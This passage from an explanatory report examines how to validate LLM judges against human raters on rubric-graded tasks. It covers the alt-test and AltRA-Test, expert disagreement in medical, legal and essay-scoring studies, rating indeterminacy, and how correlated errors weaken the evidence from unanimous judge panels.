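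Suppose three analysts and an LLM judge label the same 100 items from reports like the one on Norvane Pigments. The test then has five steps.

1. Set one analyst aside. For each item, calculate the share of the other two analysts who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded analyst.
2. Give the judge credit for the item if its share is at least as high as the excluded analyst's. Give the analyst credit on the same terms. Both receive credit for a tie.
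3. Compare the two credit rates. The judge "wins" against this analyst if a statistical test shows that its rate is higher than the analyst's rate minus a margin, ε. The usual test is a paired t-test on the differences between items.
4. Repeat the comparison for each analyst, and correct the results for the number of tests. The recommended correction keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5%.
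5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the analysts.

With yes/no labels and three analysts, the result depends only on items where the judge and the excluded analyst differ while the other two analysts agree. On most items, the judge and the excluded analyst tie, either because they give the same label or because the other two disagree with each other.

Suppose there are 18 such items, and the excluded analyst sides with the other two on 11 of them while the judge does so on seven. The analyst's credit rate is (82 + 11) ÷ 100, or 93%, and the judge's is 89%. The judge is four points behind. But with a margin of 0.15, the test statistic is

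t = (0.04 − 0.15) ÷ 0.042 = −2.6

which is strong enough to count as a win even after the correction. The judge has beaten an analyst who agreed with the other analysts more often than it did.

The test deliberately includes a margin, ε, that lets a judge win even if it is somewhat worse than the human annotator, because human labels cost more and the judge may still be the sensible choice. ε represents how much quality an evaluator will give up for a lower price. Calderon and colleagues recommend setting it to 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.15 for skilled annotators, so a judge can fall further behind skilled annotators and still win.

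To compare several judges, they recommend the average advantage probability, which is the judge's credit rate averaged over all the annotators. It estimates how often the judge's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen annotator. The winning rate is too coarse for this purpose, since with three annotators it can take only four values.

When one label is rare, a fixed margin can let a judge pass the test without assessing the reports. Suppose the three analysts agree on every item and mark only five of the 100 "not met". A judge that labels everything "met" has a credit rate of 95%, against 100% for each analyst. The five-point gap is within the margin, so the judge wins against all three and passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for imbalanced labels, and an evaluator whose outputs meet most criteria should use it.

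*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the alt-test, avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha. The test draws a random sample of the items with replacement and takes, for example, three human labels for each. It calculates alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this many times, and the judge passes if the alpha that includes its labels is above the human-only alpha minus a margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

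The margin depends on how much the humans disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The test allows the mixed panel's alpha to fall to 0.56 when the human alpha is 0.60, but only to 0.89 when the human alpha is 0.90. The formula applies to the panel size for which Omar and colleagues calibrated the test. The margin is smaller for larger panels because one replaced label has less effect. The judge that labels everything "met" would now fail, because the analysts' alpha in that example is 1.00, which leaves no margin, and replacing one analyst with the judge lowers it to 0.48.

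The newer test also works when different people label different items, as long as each item has enough labels. The alt-test assumes one fixed group of annotators, which ruled it out for 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues examined. They ran 18 models on the 20 datasets, which cover text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%), or 95 (47%) when each judge used the best of five prompting methods. Success depended mainly on the task. Because the datasets go well beyond rubric grading, the pass rate doesn't predict how a judge will do on a particular rubric. It is still a good reason not to assume that a capable model will pass.

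### What a pass permits

A judge that passes can replace one randomly chosen annotator on items like those in the sample, with the same prompt. Calderon and colleagues go further and write that researchers can then "confidently rely on the LLM's annotations for their work". That is reasonable if the researchers would otherwise have hired one annotator, but too strong if they would have used a panel.

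An LLM judge that is exactly as good as one expert should pass. But if three independent experts are each right on 90% of items, replacing their majority label with that judge's label raises the error rate from about 3% to 10%.

Neither test provides evidence about premise 2, because both use the human labels as the standard. If all the analysts make the same mistake, a judge that shares it will score better on these tests than a judge that doesn't.

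The tests also mean little when humans barely agree. If the analysts' labels are close to random, a judge that labels at random won't lower their agreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Meeting this low threshold shows only that the human labels contain some shared signal.

### Student essays

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) shows how these tests work with a real rubric. The study of automated essay scoring (AES) used 631 German essays by students on four economics tasks and four medical tasks. After training and a trial round, student assistants rated the economics essays and doctoral students rated the medical ones. Most essays had three or four raters.

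Baumartz and colleagues combined 15 open-weight models with many prompts, for 523 configurations across the eight tasks. They replaced each human rater in turn with each configuration and recalculated alpha. For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one configuration could replace at least one rater without lowering alpha. At least one configuration passed the alt-test on 90 criteria. Eight of the 103 criteria were overall scores calculated from the others.

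These numbers are less impressive than they look because each criterion had roughly 150 chances to succeed, with about 50 configurations per task in the main experiment and usually three or more raters to replace. Only 14.6% of the configurations tested on individual criteria could replace a rater without lowering alpha, and 42% passed the alt-test. Baumartz and colleagues describe their results as best-case. Some configurations will do well by luck, so anyone who chooses the best of 50 on one set of essays also needs to test it on new essays.

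Agreement among the human raters was often low as well. Their alpha ranged from −0.03 to 1.00 across criteria, and reached a level researchers consider at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 medical criteria but only five of 31 in economics. When raters judged whether responses to one economics task reached a clear conclusion, their alpha was 0.035, so low that an LLM judge could hardly reduce it. Twelve of the 103 criteria fell below the 0.2 minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend, in some cases because nearly every response received the same label.

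The result also depended on which rater the model replaced. One rater on that economics task often disagreed with the others. Removing an outlier tends to raise a group's alpha, so a model can appear to improve the panel just by replacing that rater.

Some of the failures are equally uninformative. On one medical criterion, the human raters gave every response the same label. Alpha fell from 1.00 to 0 when a model replaced one of the raters, but a single different label could have caused that drop.

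The models failed on another criterion, whether the student had made a serious attempt at the task. Human raters answered "yes" 94% of the time. In seven of the eight tasks, the models answered "yes" for every response, so they agreed with the humans on most essays but never caught a student who hadn't tried. In the main experiment, replacing a rater with a model raised alpha on this criterion in only one task.

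When Baumartz and colleagues replaced two raters with models instead of one, the number of criteria on which alpha held up rose from 89 to 93 in the main experiment. This increase isn't evidence that two models are a better substitute than one, because models tend to agree with each other more than humans do. Adding a second model can therefore raise the group's alpha even if the models agree no more closely with the remaining humans. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that graders still need to validate a model against human ratings for each task and criterion.

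### Strict and lenient judges

Two graders can understand a criterion the same way but set different thresholds for marking it "met". In the study of research plans, this accounts for nearly all the disagreement. The judges' majority vote differed from the experts' on 55% of the trained model's items, and in about 99% of those cases the experts marked the item "met" and the judges marked it "not met".

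The instructions don't obviously explain the gap. Goel and colleagues told the experts to be strict and to mark an item "not met" if the plan had any relevant weakness. Experts and judges also received the same seven guidelines, covering matters such as vagueness, poor justification and unnecessary cost. But the experts only had to answer yes or no, whereas the judges had to list every guideline that the relevant part of the plan violated, and an item counted as "met" only if that list was empty. A model that has to check for seven kinds of fault will usually find one. The experts tended to accept a plan that addressed the requirement, even imperfectly.

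It isn't clear whether the LLM judges or the experts were right. The judges followed the written rule more literally, so their labels may be better on a narrow reading. The experts may have thought a small weakness shouldn't cancel a plan's credit for meeting a requirement, or they may have read less carefully after choosing between two long plans. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

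The judges' labels would have badly misled a developer looking for faults, because the experts considered the criterion met in 78% of the cases that the panel marked "not met". But a developer who only wanted to know whether training had helped would have reached the right answer. The judges' scores were about 50 points lower than the experts', but showed almost the same improvement. The experts marked 80% of items "met" for the trained model and 74% for the untrained one. On the full test set of 685 goals, the three judges' average was 31% for the trained model and 26% for the untrained one.

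LLM judges can also be too lenient. On a set of legal items, they gave positive labels to between 55.6% and 62.9%, while humans gave them to 47.1%. A lenient judge is more dangerous than a strict one when the rubric is meant to catch omissions, because it reports that a memo contains an analysis that a lawyer would find missing. A strict judge wastes a reviewer's time on false alarms, but the reviewer has a chance to notice them.

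Strictness also varies between models. When Goel and colleagues graded the untrained model's machine-learning plans, GPT-5 marked 18% of items "met", Claude Sonnet 4 marked 23% and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 36%. Smaller models were often too lenient. In education research, Baumartz and colleagues cite two studies in which models gave lower scores than human raters, but another in which ChatGPT failed to recognise incorrect statements in medical students' answers. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for a judge's strictness without first comparing that judge with people.

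### Which grading choices raise agreement

The number of labels has a large effect on measured agreement. In DRBench Pro, judges and annotators chose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". Huang and colleagues calculated macro F1 with all three labels and again with the last two merged.

| Judge | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
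| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

All three judges improved when the labels "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" were merged, and DeepSeek moved from last place to second. Much of DeepSeek's trouble must therefore have been in telling those two labels apart. Huang and colleagues note that *ResearchRubrics*, an earlier benchmark of research reports, found the same advantage in using two labels.

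The judges gave three-way answers in both cases, so the comparison shows only that merging labels afterwards raises agreement. A judge offered only "yes" and "no" might agree with experts less often, because it would have to decide whether partial coverage counts as a "yes". The research-plan study suggests that this decision is a major source of disagreement. A criterion is easier to apply consistently if it specifies how to treat partial coverage, for example by stating that a report must give both the cause and its size to receive credit.

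More labels don't always worsen agreement. Baumartz and colleagues found no clear disadvantage for their two graded criteria, an essay's coherence (scored from 0 to 3) and its number of arguments (scored from 0 to 4). However, they measured whether a model lowered the agreement among human raters, and the humans' own agreement on these criteria was often modest. A medical education study they cite found that models' ratings differed more from human ratings as the scale became finer.

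The evidence on grading one criterion at a time is also mixed. With some prompts in the essay study, the model gave all its labels at once, while with others it gave them one after another with its earlier answers in view. The one-by-one prompts produced most of the best results in medicine, where a task had up to 20 criteria. In economics, where a task had six or seven, prompts that included a transcript of the human raters' training session did slightly better. Prompts that covered a single criterion in isolation gave no clear advantage. They never matched the human raters' agreement on the number of arguments, and they raised the best result for coherence only slightly.

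Separate requests may therefore help mainly by keeping a long rubric from overloading the judge. They also cost more, because the model rereads the essay for each criterion. With a short rubric, a combined request may be just as good.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt tends to help. Calderon and colleagues found that it generally improved their judges, while step-by-step reasoning and combining several runs didn't bring similar gains. In the essay study, the best prompt for coherence also used examples. This makes sense if the main difficulty is deciding how much is enough to meet a criterion, because an example shows that more directly than a general instruction does.

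Asking a judge to be more critical has a less certain effect. Goel and colleagues had a small model list a plan's weaknesses before grading the criteria, which made it stricter and its labels more like Claude Sonnet 4's. But Claude reproduced only about a third of the experts' "met" labels. Making a lenient judge more like Claude could therefore bring it closer to the experts at first, then make it stricter than they are. Agreement with a stronger model is a poor substitute for agreement with human experts when the stronger model has its own bias.

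Choosing a larger model may matter more than refining the prompt. In the essay study, larger models generally preserved agreement better, although the correlation was modest. Models with extra training in medicine or economics had no apparent advantage over general ones. Those specialised models had only four and eight billion parameters, so specialist training might still help a larger model.

### Where premise 1 holds

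Premise 1 is most believable for criteria that test whether a text contains a particular statement. DRBench Pro's criteria are of this kind, as is "gives the size of the fall in net profit" for the Norvane report. Baumartz and colleagues cite similar evidence from short-answer grading, where models and humans agreed more on factual criteria and definitions than on criteria that required inference or awareness of context.

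The premise fails when the rubric leaves graders to decide what counts as good enough, as it does most clearly with the research plans. HealthBench is an intermediate case, because its judge matched physicians who often disagreed with one another. Luan and colleagues compared three judges with three analysts on 4,052 items in finance, where a rubric can easily contain both criteria that specify what to look for and criteria that leave the standard to the grader. A judge could find the profit figure in every Norvane report and still disagree with the analysts about whether a hint at import duties identifies a risk.

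Most of the judges in these studies are no longer the strongest models available. Newer models may miss fewer facts and follow complicated instructions more reliably, but they won't necessarily agree with experts about what is acceptable, because a more capable model can also find more faults in a plan that an expert would accept. An evaluator can check a newer judge on a particular rubric with either replacement test, since both need only about 100 items with at least three human labels each. If the rubric has different kinds of criteria, the sample has to include enough items of each kind, or good results on the factual criteria will hide poor results on the rest.

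## Expert labels as the standard: disagreement, choice of raters and rubric validity

An evaluator who runs a replacement test treats the experts' labels as correct and measures how closely an LLM judge reproduces them. Premise 2 is that the labels are a suitable standard, but they may not be. Experts can disagree so often that there is no settled label to reproduce. A different group of people might also label the same items differently. Even experts who apply a rubric carefully can misjudge the work if the rubric leaves out what makes it good.

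### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians who checked HealthBench's grader disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the 29,511 items. About 77% of the physicians' labels were "met", and two physicians labelling at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of items. Krippendorff's alpha for these labels must therefore be a little under 0.4.

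Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of the variation in their labels. Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each of the 60,896 labels as a combination of the physician's general leniency, the criterion's general difficulty and whatever remained. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8% and the individual case for the other 81.8%. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

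The 81.8% remainder in this model includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between responses, since some responses plainly meet a criterion and others plainly don't. The split rate gives a rough way to separate the two. With yes/no labels, the variance between two physicians on the same item is half the rate at which they split, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 60% of the variation in labels comes from physicians disagreeing over the same item.

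These splits are hard to predict. The criterion the physicians were applying explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether they split. Medical specialty, the theme of the conversation and vague wording in the criterion explain very little. Borgohain and Mariathas also trained a classifier on embeddings of each item's full text, produced by a Google language model, and it did no better than chance.

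Missing information in a conversation was the most useful clue to where physicians would disagree. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, physicians split on 28.0% of items, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). Where the medicine was uncertain but the conversation was clear, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

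This makes sense if physicians fill gaps differently. Suppose a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning their age or other medicines. One physician may assume a healthy adult and accept a direct answer, while another expects the response to ask first. But two physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can still agree on whether a response mentions this. An evaluator can reduce disagreement over missing details by adding them to the conversation. However, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain.

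Part of the remaining disagreement may come from inconsistency within individual physicians. No physician labelled the same HealthBench item twice, so this can't be measured from the data. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined borderline cases repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### How low the bar can be

Premise 1 requires a judge to match an expert about as well as another expert does, which isn't hard when experts often disagree. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared eight models with physicians on five clinical tasks, where agreement between physicians ranged from 67% to 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time on a set of diagnostic cases, which matched the physicians' 67% agreement with each other. On a set of treatment-management cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with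 them 84% of the time, well short of the physicians' 95%. The tasks are too different to show which model was the better judge, but a developer told only whether each model matched physicians would be misled about how far to trust each set of labels.

In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two human experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of training together, their kappa was only between 0.45 and 0.64. An LLM agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, and the rest of the study used the LLM's ratings alone. The study reports that the human ratings gave qualitatively similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, with a kappa as low as 0.45, both the experts and the LLM could be giving many wrong scores.

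Agreement between experts can also be too uncertain to use as the standard for a judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from LLMs, two experts rated 60 replies on three measures. On the hardest measure, their kappa was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, which is so wide that almost any judge's kappa would fall within it.

Exactly two physicians labelled 94.1% of HealthBench items, so when they disagree on one of these items, there is no majority label to use. A third physician would always break the tie, but whether the result would be trustworthy depends on why the first two disagreed.

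Suppose every item has a correct label and each physician independently has a 13% chance of missing it. Two physicians will then disagree on 22.5% of items, as they did in HealthBench. A majority of three will be wrong less than 5% of the time, and two separate panels of three will reach different majority labels on about 9% of items.

Suppose instead that all physicians agree on 55% of items, and that the other 45% are toss-ups on which each physician is equally likely to say "met" or "not met". Two physicians will again split on 22.5% of items. Two panels of three will also differ on 22.5% of items, because the majority vote on a toss-up is itself a toss-up. Adding a third physician hides ties between the first two without making the labels more reproducible.

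Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes, but it is hard to say where with only two labels on most items. An evaluator who has only the majority labels can't tell at all. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered 336 multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. At least two of them agreed on 92% of the questions, but their alpha was only 0.34.

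### One judge, two panels

Reliability is how consistently raters label the same items, and validity is whether their labels measure the intended quality. Very unreliable labels can't be valid, because they are mostly noise. Reliable labels can still measure the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale can give consistent readings that are always five kilos too high.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries in which sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and the benchmark's creators published the two panels' ratings separately. Narayanan had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate the summaries too, and compared its scores with each panel's average.

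| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge looks reasonably good or completely useless depending on whose ratings it is compared with. A better model wouldn't have agreed more with the crowdworkers. Narayanan tested six models from the same family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. As size increased, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the largest model did.

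The crowdworkers agreed with each other, which careless raters don't do. For coherence, the reliability of the panel average was 0.83 for the crowdworkers and 0.79 for the experts. Evaluators sometimes correct a correlation for noise in the human ratings by dividing it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. On coherence, this correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowdworkers at 0.03.

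An evaluator who chose the more consistent panel could even have chosen the crowdworkers. SummEval reported an alpha of 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts' first round of ratings. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 only in a second round, when they could see each other's earlier scores.

The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article being summarised than on the system that wrote the summary. The system explained between 18% and 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers', which is what chance alone would produce. The article explained 11% to 16% of the crowdworkers' variance, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They were responding to something about the article that all sixteen summaries had in common. However consistent their ratings are, they are therefore no use for deciding which system summarises best.

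An evaluator can run this check before using any panel as a standard, as long as several people rated outputs from several systems. The check rules out panels that can't rank the systems, but it doesn't show that the remaining panels are valid, because their raters could be separating systems by length or style.

The study doesn't show that expertise caused the gap, because the experts had that second round and the crowdworkers didn't. It also covers only one benchmark with general ratings, and agreement on specific yes/no criteria might depend less on who applies them. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found the same pattern with two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, on three of the four qualities. On fluency, both judges and the crowdworkers had negative agreement with the experts. The judges gave much lower fluency scores than the experts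 did. Correlation ignores that kind of difference, which probably explains why this result looks worse than Narayanan's correlation of 0.43.

The choice of experts matters most where a rubric criterion leaves room for judgment. An auditor might want the Norvane report to state a risk explicitly, while a fund manager might be satisfied with a hint about import duties. Members of each profession could agree closely with one another, but where the two professions differ, an LLM judge could match only one of them.

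LLM judges can also become more reliable without becoming more valid. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote unclear parts of the rubrics for three datasets without seeing any human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase.

### When attorneys' choices and rubric scores conflict

Even well-chosen experts can label only the criteria they are given. Yang and colleagues tested whether rubric scores capture the quality of legal work, using outputs written to three intended levels of quality. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, from a private benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 outputs per task at each level, with a prompt that set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate".

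Fifty-one attorneys with a median of ten years' experience then evaluated the outputs. For a given task, an attorney saw one output from each level and either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better output in each pair, but not both. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

When Yang and colleagues pooled the attorneys' choices for each task, the resulting order of the three levels had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for pooled rubric scores. Each choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one output took 4.7 minutes.

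The gap between choices and rubric scores was much smaller at the level of individual attorneys. An attorney's choice favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task magnifies a modest advantage. If 17 attorneys independently choose correctly 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time.

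Pooling more rubric scores reduces random error, but if the rubric itself puts the outputs in the wrong order, the average will produce that wrong order more consistently.

The rubric results were weak partly because most criteria didn't distinguish between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared two outputs from different levels on the same criterion, both received the same points about three quarters of the time. On the remaining comparisons, the better output won only slightly more often than it lost. For instance, excellent outputs beat intermediate ones on 14.1% of comparisons and lost on 10.5%. Total scores were widely spread, so the attorneys hadn't simply given everything high marks. Yang and colleagues examined five rubrics more closely and found that 80% of the criteria related to one of the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. Two memos can both earn a point for mentioning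 a clause, even if only one explains what the clause means for the client.

LLM graders showed the same difference, often more strongly. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each grader favoured the output from the higher level.

| Grader | By choosing between outputs | By rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
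| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The better outputs were almost always longer, and a grader that always chose the longer output would have scored 99.3%. This result therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than attorneys do.

Yang and colleagues investigated this by asking 12 of the attorneys to repeat 300 comparisons. They kept the excellent output and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than it. The attorneys had preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time, and now preferred it only 43.7% of the time. If length helps an output as much when it is longer as it hurts when it is shorter, the two results separate into an effect of length, *L*, and an effect of everything else, *Q*:

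70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

This gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 points for everything else, so length accounts for about 66% of the attorneys' advantage over chance. With outputs of equal length, they would have favoured the excellent one about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the samples differ and the rubric figure is not adjusted for length. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for *Q* from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

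The attorneys may have been right to prefer longer memos, since a memo that covers more exceptions will usually be longer. The rewritten outputs may have differed in quality as well as length. Even so, the headline comparison of 0.908 with 0.150 overstates how much better the attorneys' choices tracked legal quality.

There are also reasons to doubt the intended order. One experienced attorney reviewed the method for producing the three levels, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels only 67% to 69% of the time. Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level just 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that senior attorneys are less impressed by length, or that they disagree with the prompt's definition of excellence.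 Since each prompt raised or lowered all six qualities together, the attorneys never had to weigh a deep but imprecise memo against a precise but shallow one, as they often would in practice.

The study still creates a problem for premise 2. Attorneys from the same pool made two sets of judgments on the same tasks, and the two sets ranked the outputs differently. Both came from experts, so "the expert's label" doesn't identify a single standard. An LLM judge that reproduced every attorney's rubric label would pass any replacement test but still rank these outputs poorly.

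### What rubric labels are good for

Defenders of rubrics can reply that rubrics have uses besides ranking outputs. A rubric shows which requirement a memo missed, and anyone can check that label against the text, whereas a choice between two memos comes without a reason. Yang and colleagues make this point themselves and suggest that attorneys could use a rubric to guide their choices between outputs.

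In Yang and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4's rubric scores put excellent outputs above intermediate ones on only 37% of tasks, worse than a coin flip. Because the scores have separate parts, the researchers could trace this result to the penalties, which they could not have done with preferences alone. Excellent outputs earned more points than intermediate ones for meeting requirements (an average of 10.3, compared with 9.4), but they also lost more in penalties (3.0, compared with 1.9). With the penalties removed, excellent outputs scored higher on 83% of tasks. Removing the penalties made little difference to the attorneys' scores.

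The reply is convincing for a developer who wants to find faults. If the Norvane tool never compares margins with a competitor's, it will keep failing that criterion, and the developer will know what to fix. Some requirements also matter regardless of the overall impression. A health answer fails if it doesn't tell a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care, however well it reads.

Premise 2 is harder to defend for total scores than for individual criteria, because being able to check each label doesn't show that the criteria cover what matters or that the total measures quality. The attorneys' labels may be a good standard for whether a memo mentions a clause but a poor one for which memo is better.

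### Items with more than one defensible label

Expert disagreement may carry information rather than reveal a defect in the standard, because some items have more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The Norvane item about risk is an example, because an analyst filling in a form with two boxes must choose between two defensible labels.

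*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, distinguishes three causes of variation in human labels. Raters may interpret an item differently, make careless mistakes, or consider several labels reasonable and pick different ones. The usual yes/no label does not separate these causes. Guerdan and colleagues propose instead asking raters for a response set, which contains every label they find reasonable. For a yes/no criterion, the set can be "yes", "no" or both.

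When analysts and judges must give a single label even to items with two defensible ones, a worse judge can have higher percent agreement than a better one. Suppose 70 of 100 items have one defensible label and 30 have two, and the analysts always choose "yes" for those 30. One judge identifies the same defensible labels as the analysts on all 100 items but answers "no" on the 30, so it agrees with them on 70 items. A second judge gets 20 of the 70 clear items wrong but happens to answer "yes" on the other 30, so it agrees on 80.

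Adding more analysts wouldn't solve this, because the same forced choices can reflect different opinions. Suppose 60% of analysts choose "yes" and 40% choose "no". If everyone who chose "no" considered it the only reasonable label, 60% of analysts find "yes" acceptable. If 30% of those who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes", the figure is 72%, and if all of them would have, it is 100%.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs on 11 rating tasks. They selected a judge with each of several agreement statistics, then measured how well it decided which outputs to block and how accurately it estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on a standard agreement statistic for rating the fluency of summaries, but Claude 3.5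 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share that were fluent. Picking GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

These results depend on simulated response sets, because the datasets contained only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, using the range they had measured in LLMs. That range was wide, from 10% to 53% on fluency, but people might fall outside it. The method also assumes that the rate is the same for every item in a task. The experiments are good evidence that forced choices can mislead an evaluator, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

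Collecting response sets takes more effort from raters, though an evaluator may not need many. In the simulations, a sample of 100 ratings in both formats was enough to correct most of the problem in the remaining forced-choice ratings. Answers of "both" would also help distinguish between the two explanations for HealthBench's splits. If physicians often accepted both labels on the items they split on, the splits would be closer to arbitrary choices than to mistakes, and a judge shouldn't lose credit for choosing either label.

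Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters how to resolve the ambiguity where possible. For the Norvane report, the criterion could require a sentence that names the risk and explains how it would delay the recovery. Analysts and judges would then probably all answer "no". But an investor who reads that earnings will recover "provided that Europe does not extend its import duties" has still received a warning, and the new criterion gives the report no credit for it. Rewriting a criterion to make it more reliable can change what it measures, so someone who understands the purpose of the evaluation has to decide whether the new version is still worth using.

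## What unanimity among LLM judges shows

When no expert is available to label an item or settle what a criterion means, an evaluator can still check whether the LLM judges agree. Premise 3 is that if every judge on a panel gives the same label, experts would give it too. Unanimity would be strong evidence for the label if the judges were independent, but they are not, so its value depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

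### Condorcet's argument

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives the mathematical case for trusting a group. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose three judges label yes/no items, each judge is right 80% of the time on both labels, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. They are therefore unanimous on 52% of items, and right on 98.5% of those. If each judge is right with probability *a*, the general rule for three judges is:

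accuracy when unanimous = a³ ÷ (a³ + (1 − a)³)

This figure is an average over both labels, and unanimous answers are less reliable for the rarer label. If the correct label is "met" for 90% of items, the judges unanimously answer "not met" correctly on 5.12% of all items and wrongly on 0.72%. About one in eight of their unanimous "not met" labels is therefore wrong, even though their errors are fully independent.

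### The effective number of votes

Judges err independently if one judge's mistake on an item doesn't make another judge's mistake on it more likely. Their errors are not independent when some items are harder than others for every judge, or when the judges share a misreading. For example, all three might, for the same reason, misread the Norvane report's remark about import duties as a clear statement of risk. The second and third votes would then add no evidence to the first.

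An evaluator who has the correct labels can measure this overlap by marking every judge's label as right or wrong, then correlating the marks for each pair of judges. If *ρ* is the average correlation and *k* the number of judges, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from comparing variances. The share of judges that are wrong varies less from item to item as a panel grows, but it falls more slowly when their errors are correlated. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose share of errors would vary by the same amount. It equals *k* when the correlation is 0 and 1 when the correlation is 1. Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 have 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.39), or about 1.7, effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise the number above 1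 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

The effective number of votes doesn't directly give the accuracy of unanimous labels, which also depends on how good each judge is and where the shared errors fall. A model that Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use for predicting majority votes can fill the gap. Each item has its own probability that a judge will get it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution whose average is the judges' accuracy and whose spread reproduces the correlation. For three judges that are each right 80% of the time, the model gives the following results:

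| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the judges are unanimous | 52% | 71% |
| Unanimous labels that are right | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Majority labels that are right | 89.6% | 82.6% |
| Majority's errors that fall on split items | 92% | 62% |

The correlated panel is unanimous more often, but its unanimous labels are wrong six times as often. High agreement within a panel can therefore be a sign of shared errors. The 90.6% also depends on how the model correlates the judges' errors. If the judges all fail together on a fixed 9% of items and err independently on the rest, the correlation is still 0.39, but only 87% of unanimous labels are right.

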